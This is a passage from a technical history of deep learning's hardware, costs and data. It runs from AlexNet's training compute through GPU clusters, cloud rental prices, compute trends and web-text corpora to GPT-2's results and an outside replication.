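Progress with hand-designed features had been much slower. The winner of the 2010 competition had an error of 28.2% on that year's test images, and the best result published between then and AlexNet was 25.7%. AlexNet's error on the same images was 17.0%. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote in 2017 that vision researchers switched to deep networks in the year or two after AlexNet, and that by 2015 better hardware and deeper networks had cut the error by a further factor of three.

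### Training compute and price

The rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, which works for transformers, fails here. A convolutional filter uses each of its parameters again at every position in the image, up to 3,025 times in the first layer. The number of multiplications in the table is a better starting point. The factor of six still applies to them, so one image takes 6 × 724 million, or about 4.3 billion FLOP. Training covered 108 million images:

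4.3 × 10⁹ × 108 × 10⁶ ≈ 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

The rule for estimating a transformer's training computation would have given AlexNet a figure twelve times too low. Training GPT-3 took about 670,000 times as much computation as training a single AlexNet network. The winning entry of seven networks must have used at least five times the computation of a single one. It probably used a good deal more, because two of the seven first trained on twelve times as many images.

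A GTX 580 cost about $500 at launch, so the two cards came to roughly $1,000, plus an ordinary desktop computer to hold them. Their combined theoretical speed was 3.2 trillion FLOP a second, and the training time implies that the program reached about 30% of it, a respectable share for code that a university group wrote itself. The equipment was within the budget of any computer science department, but very few people could have written the program.

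### The group in Lugano

A year and a half before the 2012 ImageNet competition, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues in Lugano described a CUDA program for training convolutional networks of almost any shape in *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (2011). Earlier convolutional networks on GPUs, from 2006 and 2009, had been hard-coded around the limits of the hardware. The Lugano group's machine had four graphics cards, including two GTX 580s, the model used to train AlexNet.

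The networks soon won contests. In SwissCognitive's *Interview with Jurgen Schmidhuber* (2021), Schmidhuber, the group's senior member, listed four victories: Chinese handwriting and German traffic signs in 2011, and image segmentation and finding objects in large medical images in 2012.

The traffic-sign contest got the most attention because the program did better than people. It recognised 99.46% of the signs, compared with 98.84% for the average of 32 human participants and 99.22% for the best of them, according to KDnuggets' *How Deep Learning Keeps Winning Competitions* (2012). Schmidhuber's claim that it did twice as well as humans holds for the average participant but not for the best, whose error rate implies about 98 errors on the 12,569 test images, compared with the program's 68. The runner-up among the other programs, from a team under LeCun that also used convolutional networks,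 made three times as many errors as the winner.

Traffic signs come in 43 standard designs that people made to be easy to recognise, whereas AlexNet had to distinguish 1,000 kinds of everyday object. The Chinese characters were closer in scale. Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012), in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, trained a network on about 939,000 characters in 3,755 categories, three quarters as many examples as AlexNet had and nearly four times as many categories. The error fell to 6.5%, from 10.0% for the best earlier method. On CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten categories, the Lugano group reached an error of 11.2% with eight networks, and Krizhevsky and colleagues reported 11% with a single small one.

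By February 2012 the Lugano group had graphics cards, working code, experience with a million training images and strong evidence that deep networks beat hand-designed features. The group's paper covers six benchmarks but not ImageNet.

To enter, the Lugano group would have had to do more than run its existing program on new data. A character was a grey image of 48 by 48 pixels, or 2,304 numbers, and AlexNet's input was 65 times as large. The character network had about 3.5 million parameters and needed about a tenth of AlexNet's arithmetic per image. One pass through the characters took 3.4 hours, or some 35 billion FLOP a second, compared with about 500 billion on each of AlexNet's cards. This must be partly because the Lugano program adjusted the parameters after every image, which left a card less work to divide among its processors at any moment. At that speed, training AlexNet would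 have kept all four of the group's cards busy for more than a month. Larger images would have used the cards better and shortened the training, but the group would probably have had to rewrite the program to process images in batches. The program also lacked dropout, which the Toronto group made public in 2012.

These were engineering problems, and the group in Lugano was good at engineering. LeCun's team was another plausible candidate to win the ImageNet competition. The competition ran every year with free data and a public ranking, so anyone with a working network could easily show that it worked. Without Krizhevsky, a convolutional network would probably have won within a year or two.

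ImageNet would have been harder to replace than the network, because several groups had suitable networks but only one had such a dataset. Krizhevsky and colleagues called ImageNet the "essential missing ingredient". The largest alternative, TinyImage, had 80 million pictures, but they measured only 32 by 32 pixels, and at best a quarter of them were labelled correctly. Success on traffic signs and handwriting had not persuaded vision researchers to change their methods. They needed to see networks succeed on photographs that they already considered difficult.

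### How far the case extends to language

A person had to label every image used to train AlexNet, and collecting those labels took years of work by Fei-Fei Li's group and a large paid workforce. Labels at that price could not have supported anything like the 300 billion tokens used to train GPT-3. Language models need no labels, so the labelling effort behind ImageNet was a precondition for deep learning in vision but had no equivalent in language. AlexNet's filters did not carry over directly to language either, because they depend on useful patterns being small and local, whereas a word can depend on another word several pages earlier.

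Krizhevsky and colleagues trained without unlabelled images to keep their experiments simple, but they expected that learning from unlabelled data first would help, especially once computing power grew faster than the supply of labels. Raina and colleagues at Stanford had hoped for the same in 2009. AlexNet's success in 2012 instead drew attention in vision towards training on labels alone, while learning from unlabelled text became the normal method in language.

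AlexNet's clearest contribution to language models was evidence that larger networks perform better. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that their results had improved as they made the network larger and trained it longer, and that they could improve further "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available". Sutskever, one of those colleagues, later co-founded OpenAI, so at least one person behind GPT-3 had seen these improvements first-hand.

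The AlexNet paper was thin evidence for a forecast, however. It compares a network with one about half its size, and networks with and without a certain layer, all on photographs. These comparisons suggest that larger networks make fewer errors, but they are too few to show how quickly error falls with size. Nobody could have used them to estimate the error of a network a hundred times larger, let alone one that predicted words.

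## Computing clusters and rented processors, 2012 to 2020

AlexNet fitted on two gaming cards in one desktop computer. A network with a billion parameters needs 4 gigabytes just to store them, more than either card had, and takes far more arithmetic to train. From 2012, laboratories trained such networks by linking many processors into clusters, and companies with large data centres gradually began renting processors to outsiders. Groups at Google and Stanford trained nearly the same billion-parameter network on very different clusters, so comparing the two clusters gives a good idea of how much a machine for this work had to cost.

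### A billion parameters on 1,000 machines

In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) tested whether a network could learn to recognise faces from unlabelled images. They took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos and trained a nine-layer network to reconstruct the frames, much as Raina and colleagues had done with patches of photographs. Each output depended on a small patch of the image. Unlike AlexNet, the network had separate parameters for every position, which brought the total to a billion parameters. Other large networks the group knew of had around 10 million.

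Training took three days on 1,000 Google machines with 16,000 CPU cores between them. *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks* (Dean, Corrado and colleagues, 2012) describes the software, Google's DistBelief. DistBelief spread each copy of the network over 169 machines, each holding part of the parameters. Five copies ran at once, each on a fifth of the frames. A separate set of machines, the parameter servers, stored the current value of every parameter. A copy fetched the latest values before processing each batch of 100 frames, then sent back its adjustments without waiting for the other copies. As a result, copies often worked from slightly outdated parameters, but a slow machine held up only its own copy.

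One output of the trained network could sort test images into faces and other things with 81.7% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face". When the group removed frames containing faces from the training set, the score dropped to 72.5%, so the network had learned about faces from the videos. The group then trained it further with labels, and it chose the right one of 22,000 categories for 15.8% of ImageNet photographs, a 70% relative improvement on the best earlier result.

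### A similar network on three machines

Andrew Ng, who had worked on both the Google network and the 2009 Stanford experiments, then tried to get the same result from GPUs. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (Coates, Huval and colleagues, 2013) describes the cluster his Stanford group built with Bryan Catanzaro of NVIDIA. (COTS HPC means "commercial off-the-shelf high-performance computing".) The cluster had 16 servers, each with four GeForce GTX 680 gaming cards.

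The group's first problem was moving data between machines. A GPU could compute the updates to 250 million parameters in milliseconds per image, but sending those parameters to another machine over ordinary Ethernet took at least eight seconds. The group bought InfiniBand, a network made for supercomputers, which could send them in about 0.14 seconds. They also cut each image into tiles and gave each GPU one tile and the parameters for it, so the GPUs had to exchange only the numbers near the edges of their tiles.

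Writing fast code was just as hard. The group's first kernels ran at 300 billion FLOP a second on cards capable of more than a trillion. The group then changed the network slightly so that blocks of about 96 outputs all used the same patch of the image. This made the calculation for each block an ordinary matrix multiplication, and the speed rose to between 700 and 900 billion.

Stanford used three servers, with twelve graphics cards in all, to train a network of 1.8 billion parameters in a couple of days. The network's best face detector scored 88.2%, compared with 64.7% for guessing. Stanford's network was at least as good as Google's at this task, but its higher score doesn't prove that it was better, because the training images and test sets differed a little and Stanford trained its network a few layers at a time while Google trained all the layers together.

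Google's equipment cost around $1 million and Stanford's around $20,000, according to The Register (2013), which took the figures from Wired. The $20,000 probably covers only three of Stanford's sixteen servers. Split across all sixteen, it would come to $1,250 each, less than four gaming cards at about $500 each, the earlier price of a GTX 580. If three servers cost $20,000, all sixteen would have cost a little over $100,000.

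The speed of GPUs can explain only a small part of this fiftyfold saving. Lee and colleagues at Intel measured 94 billion FLOP a second on a four-core CPU. If Google's cores were about as fast, its 16,000 cores could do some 375 trillion a second, while Stanford's twelve cards reached about 12 trillion. On paper, Google used thirty times as much computing power to train a smaller network. Some of the difference may come from how long each group trained, since Le and colleagues don't report the number of passes through the data. Much of it probably came from Google's processors waiting for one another.

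The Stanford cluster therefore made billion-parameter networks affordable for a university that had people who could write the software. Coates and colleagues hoped that others would package such code into libraries. In 2014 NVIDIA released cuDNN, a free library of tuned kernels for the common types of neural-network layer. Free programming frameworks such as Google's TensorFlow, released in 2015, called these kernels automatically. By then a researcher could describe a network in a few dozen lines and get most of the speed that experts had needed months of work to achieve.

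The Stanford group also trained a network of 11.2 billion parameters on all 16 servers in about three days. It did worse than the smaller network on every test, scoring 86.5% against 88.2% on faces and 69.4% against 73.0% on cats. *Large-Scale Deep Learning on the YFCC100M Dataset* (2015) describes a network of 15 billion parameters that ran on supercomputers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. It reports that the results were encouraging but that memory and communication between machines had become a serious concern.

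The Stanford network had 11.2 billion parameters, about 180 times as many as AlexNet, but its training used little computation for its size. Sixty-four cards running at a trillion FLOP a second for three days can do at most 1.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 36 times what AlexNet needed. In 2013 researchers could already build networks far larger than they knew how to use. The Stanford network made only a few passes through its images, which was too little training for its number of parameters.

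### Processors by the hour

Renting processors is less risky than buying even a small cluster for a group that doesn't yet know whether its idea works. Amazon began renting GPUs through its cloud business, AWS, in November 2010. The AWS post *New EC2 Instance Type* listed a machine with two NVIDIA Tesla M2050s at $2.10 an hour, with a default limit of eight machines per customer. In its press release, Amazon (2010) acknowledged that GPU computing had been out of reach for many organisations. The customers it named worked in medical imaging, finance, video and 3D rendering, and none used the service for machine learning.

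An M2050 had the same 3 gigabytes of memory as AlexNet's cards and about two thirds of their speed. A rented pair could have trained AlexNet in eight or nine days for a little over $400, nearly two years before the 2012 competition.

Amazon took six years to release its next GPU service for calculation, called P2, according to TOP500 (2016), which ranks supercomputers. In between, Amazon had added only a machine designed for graphics. By the time P2 arrived, the market had changed, and AWS (2016) listed deep learning first among its uses. The largest P2 machine had 16 GPUs and cost $14.40 an hour, according to AIwire's *AWS Beats Azure to K80 General Availability* (2016). In 2017 Amazon added the V100, at $3.06 an hour for one GPU or $24.48 for eight, according to ServeTheHome.

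Google offered an alternative, the TPU, which it had designed for its own services and used for AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. In May 2017, *Introducing the TensorFlow Research Cloud* (Stone, 2017) announced that Google would lend researchers 1,000 of its second-generation TPU boards for free. Researchers had to apply and agree to publish their work, and they received a limited amount of time. Volunteer groups later used the programme to train language models. From February 2018, paying customers could rent a board for $6.50 an hour (TOP500, *TPUs Go Public on Google Cloud*).

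The table gives the cost of 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly twice the computation used to train AlexNet, at each service's list price. The calculation uses the chips' full advertised speed, which they never reach.

| Year | Rented machine | Price per hour | Advertised speed (trillion FLOP a second) | Price of 10¹⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Amazon, 2 M2050 GPUs | $2.10 | about 2 | about $280 |
| 2016 | Amazon, 16 K80 GPUs | $14.40 | 70 | $57 |
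| 2017 | Amazon, 8 V100 GPUs | $24.48 | 126 | $54 |
| 2018 | Google, 1 TPU board | $6.50 | 180 | $10 |

The GPU speeds are for 32-bit numbers and the TPU speed is for 16-bit numbers, which are enough for most training. On 16-bit numbers a V100 is advertised at 125 trillion FLOP a second, which would cut its price to about $7, less than the TPU's. OpenAI later reached only a fifth of that speed with GPT-3, which would put the price at about $35. According to AnandTech's *Google Announces Cloud TPU v2 Beta Availability for Google Cloud Platform* (2018), early TPU customers could not yet split one model across several boards and faced restrictions on training recurrent networks. Google's boards therefore suited the transformer better than the recurrent networks it was replacing.

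By June 2018 small transformers were very cheap to train. Saeta (2018), in *Cloud TPU now offers preemptible pricing and global availability*, put the price of training a translation transformer at about $41, or $13 for customers who let Google interrupt the work whenever it needed the machine. Saeta worked for Google and was advertising its service, but the price is easy to believe because it amounts to about six hours on one board.

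### Microsoft's machine for OpenAI

A customer renting a few boards could not train a model that needed thousands of GPUs working together. OpenAI partnered with Microsoft to build larger machines. According to The Next Web's *Microsoft just built ‘one of the top five most powerful’ supercomputers* (2020), Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 with the aim of building supercomputers on its cloud service, and the first appeared in May 2020.

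Microsoft's supercomputer had 10,000 GPUs and more than 285,000 CPU cores, and each GPU server could exchange data at 400 gigabits a second, according to the company. Like Stanford's 2013 cluster, it connected commercial GPUs over a fast network, but it had about 150 times as many GPUs and a network seven times as fast. Microsoft ranked it among the five most powerful supercomputers in the world, but nobody could check this because the company had not submitted it to TOP500 for testing. Data Center Knowledge's *Microsoft Says It’s Built a Top-Five Supercomputer in the Cloud for AI* reports that the machine took only six months to design and install, which Microsoft attributed to its existing cloud business.

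Renting the 10,000 V100s that OpenAI used for GPT-3 would have cost $30,600 an hour at Amazon's 2017 list price, or about $270 million for a year. A large customer would have negotiated a discount, but the cost would still have been far beyond any university's budget. By 2020 a student could train a small transformer, a company or a well-funded laboratory could afford tens or hundreds of GPUs for a month, and only a few of the richest companies and their partners could use thousands of GPUs on one model.

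### How fast the largest training runs grew

In 2018 OpenAI published *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an analysis that became known as "AI and Compute". It estimated the computation behind well-known results since 2012 and found that the largest training runs had doubled in computation every 3.4 months, growing 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a successor of AlphaGo. The first version gave 3.5 months, according to AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*. Where a paper described its network in enough detail, OpenAI counted the operations. Its figure for AlexNet, 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, matches a calculation from the network's layers. For other papers, OpenAI multiplied the number of GPUs by their advertised speed and the training time, assuming that they did useful work at one third of that speed.

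Chips improved during this period, but OpenAI attributed most of the growth in computing power used to train models to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. Most results from 2012 to 2014 used between one and eight GPUs. From 2014 to 2016 the large ones used 10 to 100, and adding more brought little benefit until researchers learned to train with much bigger batches. OpenAI believed that even in 2018 the largest runs used hardware that cost less than $10 million to buy.

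Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, argued that the growth in training compute would soon become unaffordable. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* later added newer models to OpenAI's chart and found that training compute had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, whereas the old rate would have produced about ten doublings.

The 3.4-month figure depended heavily on DeepMind, the Google-owned laboratory behind AlphaGo. In 2017 two of its Go programs were the first models to use more than 10²³ FLOP, over ten times as much as any earlier model, according to Epoch AI's *Tracking Large-Scale AI Models*. No other model came close until Google's chatbot Meena, published in 2020. A trend line that ends at such an outlier rises faster than the computation used for typical models.

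Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, has since estimated slower growth. Researchers who went on to found it put the doubling time at 5.7 months for the decade to 2022, using methods much like OpenAI's. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* now gives a doubling time of 5.2 months for leading language models since 2020, or a fivefold increase every year. Over five years, computation would grow about 200,000-fold at OpenAI's rate and about 3,000-fold at Epoch AI's.

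### When GPT-2 became affordable

These prices and speeds make it possible to estimate when someone could first have trained GPT-2, the 1.5-billion-parameter language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI never published how much computation the training used. The blogger dynomight collected four estimates, from 1.9 × 10²⁰ to 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, and settled on 10²¹. None is strong. The lowest assumes that the model saw its training text only once, although OpenAI used several passes, and one of the highest is for a different model of the same size that trained on 14 times as much text. So 10²¹ is a reasonable middle value, but it could be several times too high or too low.

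The number of GPUs that could do this work in a month of 30 days (2.59 million seconds) is:

GPUs = FLOP needed ÷ (advertised speed × utilisation × seconds)

Utilisation is the share of the advertised speed that goes into useful work. With OpenAI's usual assumption of 33%, the sum for a V100 is:

10²¹ ÷ (15.7 × 10¹² × 0.33 × 2.59 × 10⁶) ≈ 75

The table repeats the calculation for two GPUs that researchers could buy in 2012, and for the lowest and highest estimates.

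| GPU | Advertised speed (trillion FLOP a second) | GPUs for 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP | GPUs for 10²¹ FLOP | GPUs for 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 580 (AlexNet's card) | 1.58 | 141 | 740 | 1,850 |
| Tesla K20 (2012) | 3.5 | 63 | 334 | 835 |
| Tesla V100 (2017) | 15.7 | 14 | 75 | 186 |

In 2012, 740 gaming cards would have cost about $370,000, not including the computers to hold them. That is a lot for a university but less than the reported price of the equipment Google used to find faces in YouTube videos. In 2017, renting 75 V100s for a month would have cost about $165,000. Using 16-bit numbers and running at the speed OpenAI later measured for GPT-3, 16 V100s would have been enough, for about $35,000. Google's TPU boards would have cost about $30,000 at 33% utilisation.

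Google had certainly used this much computation for other things. One Google project, included in OpenAI's analysis, automated the design of neural networks by training 12,800 small ones on 800 GPUs over 28 days. It used two to three times as much computation as GPT-2 probably did. AlphaGo Zero, in 2017, used about a hundred times as much. By this measure, a hardware overhang existed for GPT-2 by 2017 at the latest.

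Dynomight calculated that BlueGene/L, a $290 million supercomputer that Lawrence Livermore used for nuclear weapons research, could have trained GPT-2 in 41 days in 2005 if it had run at full speed. At 33% utilisation, it would have needed four months. A team in 2005 would also have struggled to find the text, since GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and Reddit opened only that year.

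Counting FLOP also leaves out memory. GPT-2's parameters take up 6 gigabytes. Adam, the training method that most language models use, also stores a proposed adjustment and two running averages for each parameter, which brings the total to 24 gigabytes before any intermediate results. A GTX 580 had 3 gigabytes, so a team in 2012 would have had to split the model across at least eight cards, and probably many more, whereas two V100s could hold it.

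Splitting the model across GPUs would have made the connections between them the bottleneck. Stanford's system worked well because each output needed only a small patch of the image, so neighbouring GPUs had little to exchange. In a transformer, every output of a feed-forward layer depends on all of that layer's inputs, so GPUs sharing a layer must exchange far more data. Coates and colleagues tested no more than 64 GPUs, and found that small neural networks gained little from so many. The Google design project and AlphaGo Zero avoided this problem because they consisted mostly of separate jobs, such as training one small network or playing one game. Their totals are good evidence that Google owned enough chips in 2016 and 2017, but weaker evidence that it could have used them all to train one language model.

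Software would also have slowed a team in 2012, since cuDNN and TensorFlow did not exist and even experts needed several attempts to get good speed from a GPU. But the most important thing missing in 2012 was the transformer, which did not exist until June 2017. A team with 740 cards in 2012 would have had to train a recurrent network, which makes poor use of many processors, and would have ended up with a worse model for the same money.

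Cheaper processors may also have helped researchers find the transformer. OpenAI estimated that training the original model took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, or about 7.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a hundredth of the computation used to train GPT-2. At 33% utilisation, eight GTX 580s would have needed three weeks for this run, and eight V100s about two days. A researcher using the GTX 580s in 2012 would therefore have tested about a tenth as many designs in the same time as one using the V100s. Dynomight describes a similar process in which cheaper computation allowed more experiments, and promising results then attracted more people and money.

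Once the transformer existed, these obstacles were small. In the second half of 2017, a company could rent V100s, use free software and train a model of GPT-2's size for the price of an engineer's salary. OpenAI announced GPT-2 about 20 months after the transformer appeared, and hardware can't explain most of that delay. Dynomight suggests that people waited because nobody knew how good a language model with 1.5 billion parameters would be, and few would spend even $165,000 to find out.

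## Web text and the growth of language models

In 2017, a team that wanted to train a model of GPT-2's size needed billions of words of text as well as processors. The text cost much less than the processors because nobody had to label it.

### How plain text becomes training examples

A program can make five exercises from the sentence "The cat sat on the mat". The first is to predict "cat" from "The", the second is to predict "sat" from "The cat", and so on to the end. The correct answer is always the next word in the sentence, so nobody has to label the text by hand. A collection of a billion words yields about a billion exercises.

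The words a language model learns to predict also carry a lot of information. Researchers often report a model's error as its perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 30 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely words, which is about 4.9 bits per word. At that rate, the 829 million words of a standard news collection from 2013 carry about 4 billion bits, more than 300 times as many as AlexNet's training labels.

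Some of these exercises are also tasks that researchers would otherwise pay people to prepare. If a web page gives an English sentence followed by its French translation, predicting the French words amounts to translating. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced GPT-2, makes this argument more precisely. Training on labelled translations minimises the same error as next-word prediction, but only at the positions of the French words, so a model that predicted every position as well as possible would also translate as well as possible. The argument does not establish whether training can get near that point. In the group's early experiments, large models did learn tasks this way, but much more slowly than from labels.

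### Where the text came from

Researchers call a collection of text a corpus. The table lists the main corpora used to train the models of this period, with sizes in gigabytes converted at about six bytes a word.

| Corpus | Makers | Source | Words | Could outsiders get it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Billion Word Benchmark (2013) | Google and others | News sites | 0.83 billion | Yes, with scripts to rebuild it |
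| BookCorpus (2015) | Toronto and MIT | Free books online | 0.98 billion | The books were free on the web |
| Google's internal news corpus (2017) | Google | News | 130 billion | No |
| WebText (2019) | OpenAI | Pages linked from Reddit | about 7 billion (40 GB) | No, but OpenAI described the method |
| C4 (2019) | Google | Common Crawl | about 125 billion (750 GB) | Yes |

Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues (2013) built the dataset for *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* from 2.9 billion words of English news that a machine-translation workshop had put online. Removing duplicate sentences left 829 million words. They chose a billion words as a compromise between what they called "the world of abundant data" and an amount that any researcher could handle. The sentences were in random order, so a model could not learn from them how one sentence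 leads to the next. Ngo, Araújo and colleagues (2021) argued in *No News is Good News* that the benchmark rewards models for imitating news style and knowing outdated facts.

BookCorpus is a collection of 11,038 free books by unpublished authors, with the sentences kept in order. More than a quarter of the books are romances. Zhu, Kiros and colleagues collected them for *Aligning Books and Movies* (2015) because they needed a model of how sentences follow one another to match film scenes to passages in the original novels. Many others then used the collection while knowing little about its contents, a problem that *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* (2021) set out to fix.

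Both are much smaller than Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation's archive of web pages, which anyone can download. By 2017 other researchers were already turning it into usable text. *Building a Web-Scale Dependency-Parsed Corpus from CommonCrawl* (2017) describes a large English corpus, which its makers released with the software that built it. However, when OpenAI tried Common Crawl for GPT-2, it found the same problem that two earlier researchers had reported, that large numbers of documents were "mostly unintelligible".

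OpenAI relied on Reddit users to select the pages for its dataset, WebText. It collected every page linked from a Reddit post with at least 3 karma, the points that users give one another. This produced 45 million links, which came to 8 million documents after OpenAI removed duplicates and all of Wikipedia, which many tests draw on. WebText depended on human judgement, much as ImageNet did, but Reddit users had already supplied it for free.

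Google took the cheaper route of filtering web text by program. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), the T5 paper, introduced C4, a dataset that Google released publicly. *CCpdf* (Turski and colleagues, 2023) gives its size as 750 gigabytes. According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), all of it came from a single snapshot of Common Crawl. The filtered text was good enough to train on, but the filters' mistakes were easy to miss. Dodge, Sap and colleagues found patents, pages from US military websites, machine-translated text and questions from the tests that researchers use to evaluate models. They also found that a filter that dropped pages containing blocklisted words had disproportionately removed text by and about minorities.

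### Google's models of 2016 and 2017

For decades the standard language model had been a table of counts. A 5-gram model, for example, records how often each word follows each sequence of four words. On the One Billion Word Benchmark, Chelba and colleagues got a perplexity of 67.6 (lower is better) from a good 5-gram model after three hours on 100 CPUs. Their best single model, which combined a recurrent network with a simpler model that looked at nearby words, reached 51.3 after ten days on 24 CPUs.

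In *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling*, Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues at Google (2016) lowered perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, to 30.0 on the One Billion Word Benchmark. They used LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network with a built-in memory, and relied more on size than on new ideas. Their smallest LSTM scored 54.1, and each larger one did better, up to the limit of a GPU's memory. The best had 1.04 billion parameters and trained for three weeks on 32 Tesla K40 GPUs.

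The figure of a billion parameters is a little misleading, because about 820 million of them sat in the last layer, which needs a separate row of numbers for each of the 793,471 words in the vocabulary. Training compared each right answer with a sample of 8,192 wrong ones, so it used few of these rows at a time and needed about a hundredth of the arithmetic in that layer. Other Google researchers later measured a speed of around 1.1 trillion FLOP a second on each card for a nearly identical model. At that speed, the whole run would have taken about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly a sixteenth of the middle estimate for GPT-2.

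Three weeks of training allowed more than 80 passes through the text. By then the network could memorise some of it, and Jozefowicz and colleagues needed dropout to limit this, as AlexNet had. The benchmark's billion words had become too few for the models that Google could train, but the group pointed out that the web held vast amounts of text. They hoped that large public datasets would do for language what ImageNet had done for vision.

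In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), Noam Shazeer, Azalia Mirhoseini and colleagues built mixture-of-experts models, placing up to 131,072 small networks, or experts, between two LSTM layers. Each expert had about a million parameters. For each word, another small network chose four experts, and the model ran only those four. The number of parameters could therefore grow enormously while the arithmetic per word hardly changed.

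On the One Billion Word Benchmark, increasing the number of experts from 4 to 4,096 lowered perplexity from 45.0 to 34.1, but the gains shrank past a billion parameters. The group suspected that the dataset was too small, so it switched to Google's internal news corpus and trained on 100 billion of its 130 billion words.

| Model | Parameters | Perplexity after 10 billion words | After 100 billion words |
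|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM without experts | 0.1 billion | 54.5 | 47.0 |
| 256 experts | 0.4 billion | 42.8 | 35.3 |
| 4,096 experts | 4.4 billion | 38.9 | 30.9 |
| 65,536 experts | 68.9 billion | 38.2 | 28.9 |
| 131,072 experts | 137.7 billion | 39.8 | 29.2 |

As suspected, the larger models gained more from the extra text. A 5-gram model that had counted all 130 billion words scored 45.3, better than the plain LSTM. The largest model, on 128 K40s, did slightly worse than the one half its size. Shazeer and colleagues thought this might be because it used too small a share of its parameters on each word.

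These models used little computation. The 69-billion-parameter model needed about 9 million multiplications a word, or something like 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for its single pass through the text. It had 45 times as many parameters as the later GPT-2 and trained on about 14 times as much text, but probably used less than a hundredth of the computation. Google chose this deliberately. Shazeer and colleagues wrote that the computation needed to train a dense model grows roughly with the square of its scale, because a larger model also needs more examples, and that computers were not improving fast enough to keep up. They wanted to train a trillion parameters on a trillion words and believed they could do so by adding hardware. So in January 2017, five months before the transformer appeared, people at Google had the text and wanted very large models, but did not expect anyone to pay for very large dense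 ones.

OpenAI's first GPT, from June 2018, was a transformer with 117 million parameters, somewhat fewer than the recurrent part of Google's 2016 model. OpenAI trained it on BookCorpus and then trained it further on labelled examples for each task.

### What OpenAI measured with GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a model that it called "a direct scale-up of GPT" in *Better language models and their implications*. Radford and colleagues trained four sizes of the model on WebText, the smallest the same size as the first GPT, and tested all four on standard benchmarks without further training. One of these benchmarks, LAMBADA, tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage that people can complete only if they have read all of it.

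| Parameters | Layers | Perplexity on Wikipedia articles | LAMBADA accuracy | Perplexity on the One Billion Word Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 12 | 37.5 | 46.0% | 75.2 |
| 345 million | 24 | 26.4 | 55.5% | 55.7 |
| 762 million | 36 | 22.1 | 60.1% | 44.6 |
| 1,542 million | 48 | 17.5 | 63.2% | 42.2 |
| Previous record | | 18.3 | 59.2% | 21.8 |

GPT-2 set records on seven of eight language-modelling datasets. The exception was the One Billion Word Benchmark, where the sentences had been shuffled, removing the links between them that GPT-2 was good at using.

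Radford and colleagues described the gains as log-linear in model size, which means that each doubling should add about the same amount. This fits the results on Wikipedia articles fairly well, where the loss fell by 0.16 to 0.23 with each doubling. It fits LAMBADA less well, since a doubling added about six percentage points at the small end of the range and three at the large end. On one test of children's books, the largest model did slightly worse than the next one down. Four sizes are also too few to tell a steady trend from one that is gradually flattening.

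On practical tasks the results were mostly poor. GPT-2 answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly, 5.3 times as many as the smallest model. When the group added "TL;DR:" to a news article to prompt a summary, the output scored barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article. GPT-2's translations into French were slightly worse than replacing words one by one using a dictionary. It did better translating from French, which surprised the group because they had tried to remove all non-English pages from the training data. About 10 megabytes of French remained, roughly 500 times less than translation researchers normally used.

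A model trained on 8 million web pages may already have seen the text it is tested on. Radford and colleagues checked for this by measuring how many of the eight-word sequences in the tests also appeared in WebText, the training set. On average 3.2% did, while 5.9% appeared in the tests' own training sets. Excluding every LAMBADA passage with any overlap lowered the model's accuracy only from 63.2% to 62.9%.

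Radford and colleagues expected further gains mainly because even their largest model was still underfitting, meaning it had not learned all it could from its training text. It did about equally well on pages it had trained on and pages it had not, and more training still improved it. AlexNet had the opposite problem, overfitting. OpenAI also reasoned that tasks such as translation and summarising are part of predicting text, so they should improve along with it, given more data and computation. The group cited Baidu's 2017 measurements as evidence of a similar trend. The hypothesis had some support, but the model was close to useless on many tasks, so other laboratories were understandably not convinced at first.

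The GPT-2 paper doesn't name the hardware, but it thanks several Google employees for help with training infrastructure, so OpenAI probably used Google's TPUs. These employees included some of the people best placed to build a rival to GPT-2 inside Google, such as Shazeer and Zak Stone, who had announced Google's free TPU programme.

### How quickly outsiders rebuilt it

OpenAI at first released only the smallest GPT-2 model. It withheld WebText, the training code and the larger models, citing the risk of misuse, but acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work. In May 2019 it published the 345-million-parameter version.

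By early June an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich had trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The student, who described the project in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, had never used a TPU or a transformer before. The work took about 200 hours, mostly in April and May, and collecting the data and testing the code cost €600 to €800. Google lent the expensive part, a cluster of TPUs that ran for around a week. The student had to guess several unpublished details and published no test scores with the account, so it's unclear how close this model came to OpenAI's.

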